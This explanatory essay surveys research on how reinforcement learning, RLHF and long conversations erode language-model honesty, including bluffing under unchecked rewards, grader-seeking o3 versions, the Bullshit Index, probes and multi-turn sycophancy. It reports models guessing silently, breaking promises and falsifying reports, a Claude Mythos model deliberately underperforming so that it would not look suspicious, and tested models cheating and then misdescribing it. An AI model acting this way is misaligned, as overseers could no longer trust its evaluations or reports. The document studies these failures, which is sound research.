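$$(1-c)\log P(\text{success}) + c\,\log\bigl(1 - P(\text{error})\bigr)$$

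The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so this objective keeps pushing the system towards success even when success has become rare.

They trained a single mathematics model with this method at five levels of caution, which the prompt described in words. When told to be quite careful and avoid guessing, the model gave wrong answers to 8.9% of the AIME problems, compared with 79.1% when told always to attempt an answer. The share it solved was only 3.1 percentage points lower, so most of the wrong answers were evidently guesses it could have withheld. A comparison model trained with the ordinary reward sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was guessing, which a user who saw only the final answer would not have known. One solution ended with "Given the time constraints, I'll guess 1".

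Caution can even improve results when mistakes are irreversible. In Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game, a model with a fallback reward of 0.5 won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model rewarded only for winning won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Its errors were concentrated in later turns, when a win had become unlikely and a safe move earned nothing.

### When an unchecked claim beats a checked one

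In the cases so far, the checker could determine whether each answer was right, but many claims can be checked in only one direction. A failed test proves that a program has a bug, but passing every test does not prove that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens when training rewards a claim that nobody can verify.

Their model reads a Python function and can call it correct, which earns a reward of *b* without any check. It can instead call the function buggy and supply an input on which it fails, which earns *r* if a program confirms the failure and nothing otherwise. The researchers deliberately did not test functions that the model called correct, so each buggy function stood in for one whose bug the tests miss.

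Consider a buggy function. Calling it correct is a bluff that certainly earns *b*. An honest attempt earns *r* with probability *p*, the rate at which the model finds a valid counterexample, for an average of *pr*. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If *k* of the *n* answers are bluffs, their expected advantages over the average are

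$$\text{bluff: } \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr) \qquad\qquad \text{attempt: } \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

Every group that contains both kinds of answer therefore favours the bluff when *b* is greater than *pr*, and the attempt when it is smaller. The prediction is that honesty survives when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Before this training, an attempt by one of the coding models had a 0.735 chance (*p*) of producing a confirmed bug, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be more than 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". If it were only 1.2 times as large, the average reward for an attempt would be 0.88, compared with a certain 1 for answering "correct", and training would teach the model to stop looking for bugs.

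Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions, with two coding models, a mathematics task and several versions of a logic task, which is to decide whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. None of the runs with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where a bluff was possible. Runs with a ratio far enough below 1 did collapse, usually to honest verdicts in 3% or less of those cases. On one version of the logic task, a probe of the collapsed models' internal activity could still separate the true cases from the false ones. The models were small and most conditions had only a few runs, but the prediction used no fitted constants.

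When the ratio was just below 1, honesty could still recover. A checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at them and *p* rises. Honesty recovers if *pr* exceeds *b* before bluffs have replaced the attempts. In one version of the logic task with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four runs, then returned to between 68% and 85%. A comparison "lottery" rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. It gave the model no reason to improve its attempts, and honesty collapsed in every lottery run below the threshold. Two rewards with the same initial average can therefore lead to opposite results, depending on whether they are based on the facts.

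The mathematics task connects this with the penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend. In this task the guaranteed reward is for "I don't know", so collapse means that the model says it doesn't know the answers to problems it could solve. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered. In two runs with a ratio of 0.78, equivalent to a penalty of about 9 for each error, it stopped answering almost entirely. In a run at 0.94, a penalty of about 3, it kept answering. A penalty of 9 should make a model answer only when it is at least 90% sure, and some of the problems were presumably easy enough for it to be that sure. Like Arora and colleagues' fallback reward, the penalty made the model withdraw almost entirely when it should have been selective.

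### The early dip and the ceiling

Runs with a ratio above 1 often became less honest before they improved. Half of the functions in the coding task really were correct, and on those "correct" was the right answer. Reinforcing it there also made the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy functions. Bottman and Oblomkov add this effect to their condition. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest when

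$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here *p̃* is the current success rate, weighted towards the functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. *κ* is the pull from the correct functions relative to the pull from the buggy ones, scaled by how much learning about one kind carries over to the other. *κ* starts high and shrinks as the model's verdicts on the correct functions become consistent. In the coding task, the right-hand side started at the equivalent of a ratio of about 2.1.

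The same carry-over also works in the other direction, which sets an upper limit on the reward for bug reports. If the reward is too high, the model calls correct functions buggy. From their measurements, the researchers put this limit at a ratio of about 2.2 for code, barely above the level needed to avoid the dip. The rewards in the table are for the model with a *p* of 0.735.

| Ratio *pr*/*b* | Payment for a confirmed bug, if "correct" pays 1 | Result for the coding models |
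|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.29 | Collapse into bluffing |
| 1.25 | 1.70 | Honesty falls nearly to zero and is still recovering when training ends |
| 2 | 2.72 | Honesty survives, and the models accept 79% and 78% of correct functions |
| 3 | 4.08 | Models find most bugs, but accept only 45% and 52% of correct functions |

Before training, the two models accepted 80% and 74% of correct functions. So a developer who responded to bluffing by greatly increasing the reward for honesty would have replaced one kind of false statement with another. A test that measured only how many bugs the models reported would not have revealed this, since the models scored 93% and 87% on that measure at a ratio of 3. Leaving the correct functions out of training removed the dip in the one run where this was done, but by step 30 the model called every correct function buggy.

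Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with large rewards for checked claims and reducing them later. The large rewards raise the model's success rate and let it settle the cases that cause the dip, so it can then stay honest with a smaller reward. They tried this on a harder version of the logic task, where *p* was 0.66. Training that rewarded only valid proofs raised *p* to 0.77. They then set *r* at 1.39 times *b*, which gives a ratio of 1.07 for the improved model and 0.92 for the original. In three runs, the improved model was never less than 67% honest and ended at 78–82%. The original model, trained with that reward from the start, fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%.

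Rewarding only proven claims would be simpler, and it kept the models at least 90% honest in the logic task. But for code, a model would then get no reward for saying that a correct program is correct.

### Reports on a system's own success

An AI agent's claim to have finished a job is often rewarded without a full check. If a report of success earns the reward whenever the tests miss a fault, and a report of failure earns nothing, then admitting failure is never the better choice, however capable the agent is. This follows from the payoffs in Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis, though they did not study agents' reports.

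An agent may overclaim regardless of the reward because it sincerely misjudges its work, meaning that it would give the same assessment if nothing depended on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected both results. One recurring failure was poor judgement about what counts as publishable research, which would lead an agent to overrate its results under any reward.

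To separate the two explanations, researchers need to change what a model thinks is rewarded and see whether its statements change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader favoured one behaviour and that users or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows which preference the model follows.

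Most of the preferences were about harmless coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more, on average, across 14 sets of coding tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. The models' choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

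The researchers then tested the model's honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed the tool to complete its assignment.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

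The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, in which the model could falsify figures in a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty, so the change was in what its honesty depended on. A model like this might report its results accurately wherever it expects someone to check them, and an evaluation would be weak evidence of how accurately it reports elsewhere. The late version's 87% was also close to its rate before it saw any of the documents.

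Højmark and colleagues tested other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found that none accounted for the change. These versions did not go through the safety training that released models receive, so the figures do not describe any product. But they show that training for task success can make a model's statements depend more on what it expects a grader to reward. The tendency was stronger in models trained to cheat on coding tests. For one coding-style preference, the average shift towards the grader's choice was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version trained to cheat.

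More recent systems show signs of this. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic has described a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own tests of cybersecurity skills. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor read the full record of each attempt, but it could miss cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that all five leading models cheated at least sometimes. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, they described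 what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their other answers were false or at least generous, and lack of information is an unlikely cause because the models could have read what they did in their own records.

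## Whether the belief changes or only the statement

When a chatbot wrongly says a television has 8K resolution, its network may represent the wrong resolution, or it may represent the right one while the chatbot states a different one. The customer is misled either way, and a test that only marks answers right or wrong can't distinguish the two cases. They need different fixes, because in the first case the system needs better information, while in the second it already has the information and needs an incentive to report it.

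### Mistakes, lies and bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described another way of failing in the essay *On Bullshit* (1986). A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says the motive behind such speech is "unconcerned with how the things about which he speaks truly are". A bullshitter can therefore say many true things and still be at fault, because he would have said the same things if they had been false.

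Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply this to language models. They argue that lying and hallucinating both require some concern for truth, whereas a language model is designed only to produce human-like text. They distinguish soft bullshit, which is produced without concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which is also meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, and suggest more tentatively that it also produces the hard kind if its design gives it something like intentions.

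Critics object that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit was made for people. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a Times Higher Education article whose author has also published a reply, says that Frankfurt's project was moral and that Hicks and colleagues misunderstand both the philosophy and the technology. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, objects that a language model is not an agent.

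The argument of Hicks and colleagues has a more practical weakness for studying drift. If everything a language model writes is bullshit because of what the model is for, the label applies equally before and after RLHF, so it can't be used to detect a change. Detecting one requires a measure that comes in degrees and a way to find out what the model represents as true.

### What would count as a belief

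A language model trained to predict text might track which sentences are true because that helps it predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make this point in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, in reply to some sceptics who say that a model cannot know or believe anything because all it does is predict text. They argue that the sceptics confuse a system's goal with the way the system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and people still track the truth in some areas because it helped them reproduce. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it an open empirical question whether any model tracks the truth. Their reply also counts against the argument that models must be indifferent to truth because nobody designed them to represent it.

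Researchers can find out what people believe by offering them bets, or by paying them for forecasts under a proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein thought neither would work on language models, because models can't be paid and did little except produce text. The limit to text has become less of an obstacle since 2024, because many models now work as agents and make long series of choices. Damani and colleagues also found a substitute for payment by training models with a reward based on the Brier score. But that reward trains a model to state better confidence figures, so it doesn't show what the model represented before the training.

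Researchers can read and alter every number inside a language model, an advantage they lack when studying a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal marker that tags a sentence as true or false, or with a degree of confidence. They set four standards for the marker, which it can meet to varying degrees. It should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to have learned. It should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation are not both marked true. It should work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it when generating text.

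The usual tool for this search is a probe, a small separate model that takes the network's internal activity as input and predicts whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded from that activity, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that correlates with truth in the test sentences, such as how familiar their subjects are.

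### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues avoid the dispute over real beliefs by using the term "effective belief" for how a model internally represents reality. In each of their 1,200 marketplace scenarios, a customer chooses among three products and sees only the prices. The chatbot also has a table listing eight attributes of each product. For the main experiment, the researchers changed the cheapest product's entry for the feature the customer wanted. They chose the cheapest product because finding the feature there would please the customer most, which gives the chatbot the strongest incentive to claim that the product has it.

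In one example, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The table lists two models with one and gives no filter type for the cheapest model. Before RLHF, the chatbot named the two suitable models and recommended the cheaper of the two. After RLHF, it recommended the cheapest model in the table, saying it "may meet your requirement", and did not mention that its filter type was missing.

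RLHF had much the same effect on the older Llama-2-7b as on Llama-3-8b. The figures are the shares of cases in which the chatbot claimed the feature, before and after RLHF.

| What the chatbot's table showed | Llama-3-8b | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% to 97.8% | 76.5% to 94.5% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% to 84.5% | 22.3% to 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% to 67.9% | 18.8% to 70.9% |

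The claims came loose from the facts, as the weaker association between table and claim also shows. To find out whether the beliefs did too, the researchers asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about each product: does it have the feature, yes or no? They took the probability of the first token of the reply as the belief *p*. A second language model read the sales conversation and recorded the claim *y*, which is 1 if the chatbot said the feature was there and 0 if not. The Bullshit Index is

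$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here *μ*₁ is the average belief when the chatbot made the claim, *μ*₀ is the average when it did not, *σ<sub>p</sub>* is the standard deviation of the beliefs, *q* is the share of cases with a claim, and *r* is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim. An index near 1 means that claims are almost uncorrelated with beliefs, while an index near 0 means that they are strongly correlated, either positively, as an honest speaker's would be (*r* near 1), or negatively, as a consistent liar's would be (*r* near −1).

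Suppose a model puts the chance of a feature at 90% for 50 products and at 10% for another 50. Before training, it claims the feature for 45 of the first group and 5 of the second, so the correlation *r* is 0.8 and the index is 0.2. After training, its beliefs are the same, but it claims the feature for 49 of the first group and 40 of the second, so *r* drops to 0.29 and the index rises to 0.71. In the experiment, the index rose from 0.379 to 0.665.

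RLHF increased the rate of claims most where the model's measured belief in them was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model "doesn't become confused about the truth" but becomes uncommitted to reporting it. An honest mistake would give a low index, because the claim would match a wrong belief.

This reading is plausible, but the index alone does not establish it. The correlation would also fall if training had made the measured beliefs noisier while the chatbot's policy about claims stayed the same. The direct check would be to score the yes-or-no answers against the product table before and after training, but the published comparison is between beliefs and claims. That comparison does show that the same network was more likely to claim a feature when talking to a customer than when answering a yes-or-no question about it.

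The belief measure has other problems. An answer to a multiple-choice question is itself a statement, and training can alter it. The question also had no "I don't know" option, although the table gave no information in a third of the cases. In those cases, the chatbot could conceal only its own ignorance. Liang and colleagues warn that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty, and that the index suits simple assistant tasks better than mathematics or programming. Both Llama models are small and now old, and they were trained on ratings from a simulated customer, who may have been easier to please than a real one.

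The index was 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a wider set of assistant roles. I put little weight on these figures.

The researchers used only cases in which the product had a stated drawback, so the correct belief was always the same. A correlation means little when one of its two quantities hardly varies. The published correlations also do not fit the formula, which would give GPT-4o-mini an index of 0.52 for its correlation of −0.48.

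RLHF also increased paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Paltering harmed customers' outcomes more after RLHF, and the loss associated with it rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale. A fact-checker who marked each sentence separately would miss this kind of deception. The labels are uncertain, though, because human judges agreed only slightly about which answers were paltering.

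### A probe fitted before training

Bottman and Oblomkov looked inside the network instead of asking it questions. When the reward in their logic task for an unproved verdict of "derivable" (the goal follows from the given facts and rules) was too high, the trained models gave that verdict almost every time. Before this training, the researchers had fitted a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the network's internal activity and classifies a case as derivable if the sum is above zero. The probe was 99% accurate, and they later applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed.

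The probe still scored a randomly chosen derivable case higher than a randomly chosen underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. But the underivable cases' average scores, which were between −9 and −18 in models that stayed honest, were between +2 and +13 in the collapsed models, compared with +22 to +27 for derivable cases. With its original cutoff at zero, the probe now classified 55% to 98% of the underivable cases as derivable, as the models did.

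The claim that the probe "still reads the truth" is therefore right about the order of the cases, but the probe misclassifies most of the underivable ones. Its numbers are off but still separate the cases, like those of the forecaster who says 75% on wet days and 25% on dry ones. Moving the cutoff would correct most of its errors. A new probe fitted to each collapsed model was 97.5% to 98.8% accurate, so training had destroyed very little of the information.

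It is harder to say whether the collapsed models still *believed* the truth. The original model answered nearly every case correctly, so a probe fitted to it could have learned to detect the answer the model was about to give as easily as the truth. We would expect the observed shift in scores towards "derivable" if the probe detected some of both. A model that says "derivable" every time also doesn't use the distinction in its verdicts. By the standard of use, the distinction therefore no longer works as a belief there, however well a probe can decode it.

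An experiment that changed a model's internal activity and measured the effect on its answers would be better evidence. Bottman and Oblomkov cite two 2026 studies of models that hold back an ability on purpose, where editing the activity could restore the ability. There is a weaker hint in their own runs, where some models became much less honest and then recovered as training continued, and the original probe classified cases correctly in those models at the end.

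### Confidence lost and recovered

Loss of calibration raises the same question, since an overconfident model may have changed its estimate or only how it expresses it. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared seven open models with the versions their developers had released after further training. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, accuracy changed little, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66. For Gemma-3-27B, accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%, while ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.48. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

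*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) traces such overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which training on pairs of answers makes a model favour the preferred answer more strongly than people do. If 60% of people prefer an answer, the model may come to favour it almost every time. The effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is right. The Bullshit Index uses the same kind of probability to measure a model's beliefs, so this also affects how we should interpret the index.

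Hu and colleagues found that much of the lost calibration could be recovered without any training. They merged the two versions of each model, giving every weight in the network a value between its old one and its new one. In the simplest form,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

where *θ* stands for the weights and *λ* is the share taken from the later version. Their main results use a variant that interpolates along an arc. These are two results for Llama-3.1-8B:

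| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy and ECE after | Accuracy and ECE when merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, *λ* = 0.7 | 31.5% | 29.1%, 0.320 | 33.0%, 0.065 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks), *λ* = 0.9 | 46.5% | 50.7%, 0.198 | 51.0%, 0.074 |

The merged models were slightly more accurate than either parent. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the best merge scored more than 4 percentage points higher than the later version on MMLU-Pro.

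The improvement from merging doesn't show that the later version had kept its good estimates, because merging brings back weights from the earlier version, and the estimates could have come from those. The BBH result is more informative. A 10% share of the old weights removed more than half of the calibration error, which suggests a shallow change that a small step back toward those weights can largely undo.

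Rescaling gives a cleaner test, because it adds nothing from the old model. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a single constant before turning them into probabilities, which lowers its confidence without changing its choice of answer. According to Xiao and colleagues, earlier studies consistently found this the most effective way to restore calibration, though the researchers in one study doubted how well it works. If a single constant is enough to restore calibration, the model's confidence must still have carried information about which answers were right. Rescaling could not have helped the RLVR model that Damani and colleagues tested on HotpotQA, because its stated confidence was the same for right and wrong answers.

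### Evidence that the representation moves

In other experiments, training also changed the inside of the network. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 study by Nabi in which a newly fitted probe was as accurate after reinforcement learning as before, but training had rotated the direction it had to read, so a probe fitted before training could gradually fail. They also cite Taufeeque and colleagues, who found that after RLVR a probe fitted to the task's own subject could still tell hacked code from honest code, while general probes for deception did much worse. But Fel and colleagues found that a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable afterwards.

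None of these results shows a model losing its knowledge of a fact because people preferred a falsehood. However, the experiments with the clearest results were poorly suited to detecting such a loss. The product table and the logic task's facts and rules were in the prompt, so the model only had to read them or reason from them. In the logic task, a "derivable" verdict also earned a higher reward with a valid proof than without one, so even a bluffing model had some incentive to keep working out what followed from the rules. Neither safeguard applies to a fact that a model must recall from pretraining, and repeated training on a popular misconception might weaken that recall.

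The accuracy figures give a rough idea of how large such losses are. Of the seven models Hu and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro, four became less accurate after further training, by 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of that loss may also be in what the models say rather than what they believe, given how much accuracy merging restored in the larger models. But tests like these cover academic subjects, and raters' misconceptions are more likely to concern other things.

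### What each explanation means for repair

If only the statement has changed, developers can often repair it with little effort by rewarding accurate reports, rescaling confidence, or simply asking for accuracy. The instruction that sharply reduced sycophancy in *FIGS* contained no new facts about the questions, so the models must have been able to give most of the better answers already. Developers who have the model's weights from before and after the training can also merge them, but this weakens the effects of the later training. As the share of old weights grew, Hu and colleagues' merged models followed instructions less well and produced more toxic text.

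Developers could also use a probe to flag answers that conflict with the model's internal estimate. They would have to check the probe regularly on cases with known answers, since the logic experiment shows that its cutoff can fail even when its ranking is still accurate. Rewarding a model for satisfying the probe risks teaching it to change the probe's reading instead of its own answer. In the work by Fel and colleagues, the probe remained largely reliable even when its score was part of the reward, as long as the training method could not adjust the network directly through the probe.

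If the model's internal representation is wrong, none of these methods will help. A probe would identify the error as the model's belief, and a reward for sincerity would reinforce it. The model needs correct information from outside. Xiao and colleagues supplied some by training aligned models further on questions with known answers, which reduced expected calibration error from 14–20% to 2–7%. When they continued this training to improve accuracy, calibration eventually got worse, and they had to add a penalty for calibration error to control it.

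When the model never had the information, as with the features missing from the product table, it has no hidden belief to recover, and there is often no fact to teach it. The chatbot should say that it doesn't know, and the reward has to favor that answer.

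## What happens in long conversations with one user

A chatbot's answers can also drift without further training, as the transcript it uses to write each reply gets longer. Some chatbots add notes from earlier chats or a short profile of the user to that transcript. In a private chat, the user is often the only person who can correct the chatbot's error, and the error may have come from the user.

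### How earlier turns affect the next answer

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, describe drift of this kind as a change in the probability of an answer *y* to the same question *x*:

$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \;\longrightarrow\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

The empty set means that the model sees only the question, and *c* is everything else it has accumulated. Suppose a user insists that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, and the model replies that this may be true of some lights. That reply becomes part of *c*. Pretraining favours text that fits what came before, so the concession can make further agreement more likely, even though it added no information about traffic lights. Stored memories can have the same effect in later conversations. OpenAI reported that, in the GPT-4o episode, user memory sometimes made sycophancy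 worse.

### When a user keeps pushing back

In an early test, *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) gave ten models classification questions and challenged each answer. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so the changes were not random. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But because about 88% of its first answers were right, it lost roughly nine right answers per hundred questions and could correct at most three or four wrong ones.

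Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models over five turns. In their debates, the user repeated the same sentence of disagreement without giving an argument. GPT-4o kept its position for an average of 4.67 turns, and the smallest Qwen model for 0.83. When the user's question contained a false assumption and the user then defended it, GPT-4o resisted for only 2.92 turns.

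Alignment training had mixed effects on sycophancy in Hong and colleagues' tests, although they conclude that the training amplifies it. After such training, five of six open models gave in sooner on questions that assumed a stereotype, but four of the six held out longer on questions that assumed a false fact.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test on recent models. They used 100 questions with false assumptions, for example that traffic lights use weight sensors. A second language model played a user who firmly believed the assumption, read each reply and answered with a new argument, usually a fallacy, for up to 25 turns. A model "collapsed" if it stated the false claim as a general truth in its own voice.

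| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |

The figures include only two to eight questions per model where the first reply did not give the correct position, so ignorance explains few of these failures. A five-turn test would have missed many of the failures. GPT-5.6 Terra kept its position for five turns on 75 questions, then abandoned it on 40 of them.

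The same models collapsed less often when the user defended a stereotype, at rates of 20% to 62% after 25 turns. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises endorsing stereotypes, while no equivalent training teaches a model to hold on to a fact.

These rates depend heavily on the simulated user. Within five turns, DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate was 20% with the fixed script from Hong and colleagues and 50% with the adaptive user. Few real people would defend a mistake about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the figures are better read as stress-test results than as estimates of everyday failure.

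Tang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning, where available, at the point of collapse. On the false-assumption questions, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 83% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek and 50% for Claude. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning included a statement that agreeing would be a lie and a plan to add a corrective note, but the note was missing from the reply.

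The researchers infer that the models were pleasing the user and had not lost the knowledge. That is probably right about the traffic lights. In general, though, the model had usually given the correct answer earlier in the conversation, so it could mention that answer in its reasoning without still favouring it.

The evidence that one concession leads to another is weaker. Tang and colleagues found that partial concessions did not reliably predict a later collapse, and models sometimes recovered from them. In the debates run by Hong and colleagues, the smallest Qwen model changed sides 2.63 times on average, so its first concession was often not final.

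Failures become more common later in a conversation. *FIGS* scored five replies per conversation. Of the sycophancy failures that the judge quoted under the ordinary prompt, 6% came from the first reply and 31% came from the fifth. The judge quoted the clearest failure, so some may have started earlier. The increase could come from the user's pressure building up, from the model's own earlier concessions, or from both. Researchers could separate the two causes by removing the concessions from a transcript, keeping the user's messages, and seeing whether the next reply changes.

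### Updating on reasons and giving in to pressure

A model that changes its answer may be doing the right thing. Bayes' rule gives the standard:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{user says this} \mid \text{claim is true})}{P(\text{user says this} \mid \text{claim is false})}$$

An AI system should give some weight to a user's first objection, because users are sometimes right. It should give no weight to the tenth repetition if the user would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. It should give much more weight to a document that would be very unlikely to exist if the claim were false.

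*FIGS* has separate rules for pressure and new evidence. In its running example, a team lead believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model has said that this is unproven. The model has reason to change its view if it receives a verified message in which the colleague admits this, but not if the team lead only says, "I need you to take my side." Under the ordinary prompt, models gave way to pressure in an average of 33% of the sycophancy conversations.

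The judge never recorded a model failing to change its answer when given good evidence, even when the prompt told models to put accuracy first. A longer conversation can therefore make an answer more accurate if it adds new facts, and resisting pressure did not make these models ignore good evidence. However, the evidence in the test may have been unusually clear.

A test that counts every change of answer as sycophancy will penalise justified changes. *FIGS* applied the counting method of Hong and colleagues to 55 conversations in which the user supplied valid new evidence. The method recorded a change of side in 25 of them, and the *FIGS* judge found nothing wrong in 14 of those.

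They also repeated part of SycEval, an earlier test that challenges answers to mathematical and medical questions. They checked 20 conversations that SycEval's method had flagged and their own judge had cleared. In nine, the model had corrected a wrong answer, and in the other eleven it had kept a right answer but SycEval's grader had misread the reply.

A good test would vary the user's reasons separately from the user's insistence. For the same question, the user could give a sound argument in one conversation and merely disagree in another. A model that updates well would change its answer often in the first and rarely in the second. One that capitulates would change its answer about equally often in both, and a stubborn one would rarely change it in either. The test also needs arguments that sound good but are wrong, because a model may be honestly persuaded by an argument it cannot check.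 Such persuasion may explain some of the collapses in *SPINE*, since its simulated user offered a new argument every time.

### The effect of history, memory and long reading

Context can affect a model's answer even when the user has never argued about the question. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students made an average of about 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which a Reddit forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

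Each model answered without context, with a student's conversation history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
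| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this may have mattered more than the facts about the user. Knowledge of the user cannot explain the whole effect, because synthetic conversations unrelated to the student also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT 5.1's stable results show that a model can have access to a user's history without becoming more agreeable, at least on these ten conflicts.

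Geng and colleagues studied shifts in models' stated views by having pairs of models discuss moral dilemmas and safety questions for up to ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate and in 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position in 24.9% and 27.2% of cases, respectively.

They also had models read long political texts. Grok 4 then changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%, generally towards the politics of the text. When the models researched a topic themselves, their stated views changed less, perhaps because the research tool kept only short excerpts and summaries.

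Specific arguments in the texts do not seem to explain all of this. In a smaller test, the researchers masked the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question, and Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts. Long books would still contain plenty of relevant material after this masking, so the test does not prove that general framing caused the changes.

Most of these questions have no agreed right answer, so a changed answer is not necessarily less accurate. A good argument in a debate should sometimes change a model's answer. But users may not realise that the answer depends on text the model processed earlier.

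### How agreement misleads a careful user

The user's beliefs can drift as well. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a new medicine is causing her headaches. She asks a chatbot about it repeatedly and treats each reply as independent evidence. She assumes that a reply would support her suspicion 60% of the time if the medicine were the cause and 40% of the time if it were not. Each agreeing reply multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After five agreeing replies she is 88% sure, and after twelve she is over 99% sure.

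If the chatbot agrees with everything, she would have received the same twelve replies whether or not the medicine was to blame. She should still be at 50%. If it agrees automatically with probability *π* and is otherwise impartial, each agreement should multiply her odds by

$$\frac{\pi + 0.6(1-\pi)}{\pi + 0.4(1-\pi)}$$

When *π* is 0.5, this is about 1.14, so twelve agreements justify 83% confidence. A disagreement keeps its full weight because automatic agreement can't produce one, so a single disagreement should cancel about three agreements.

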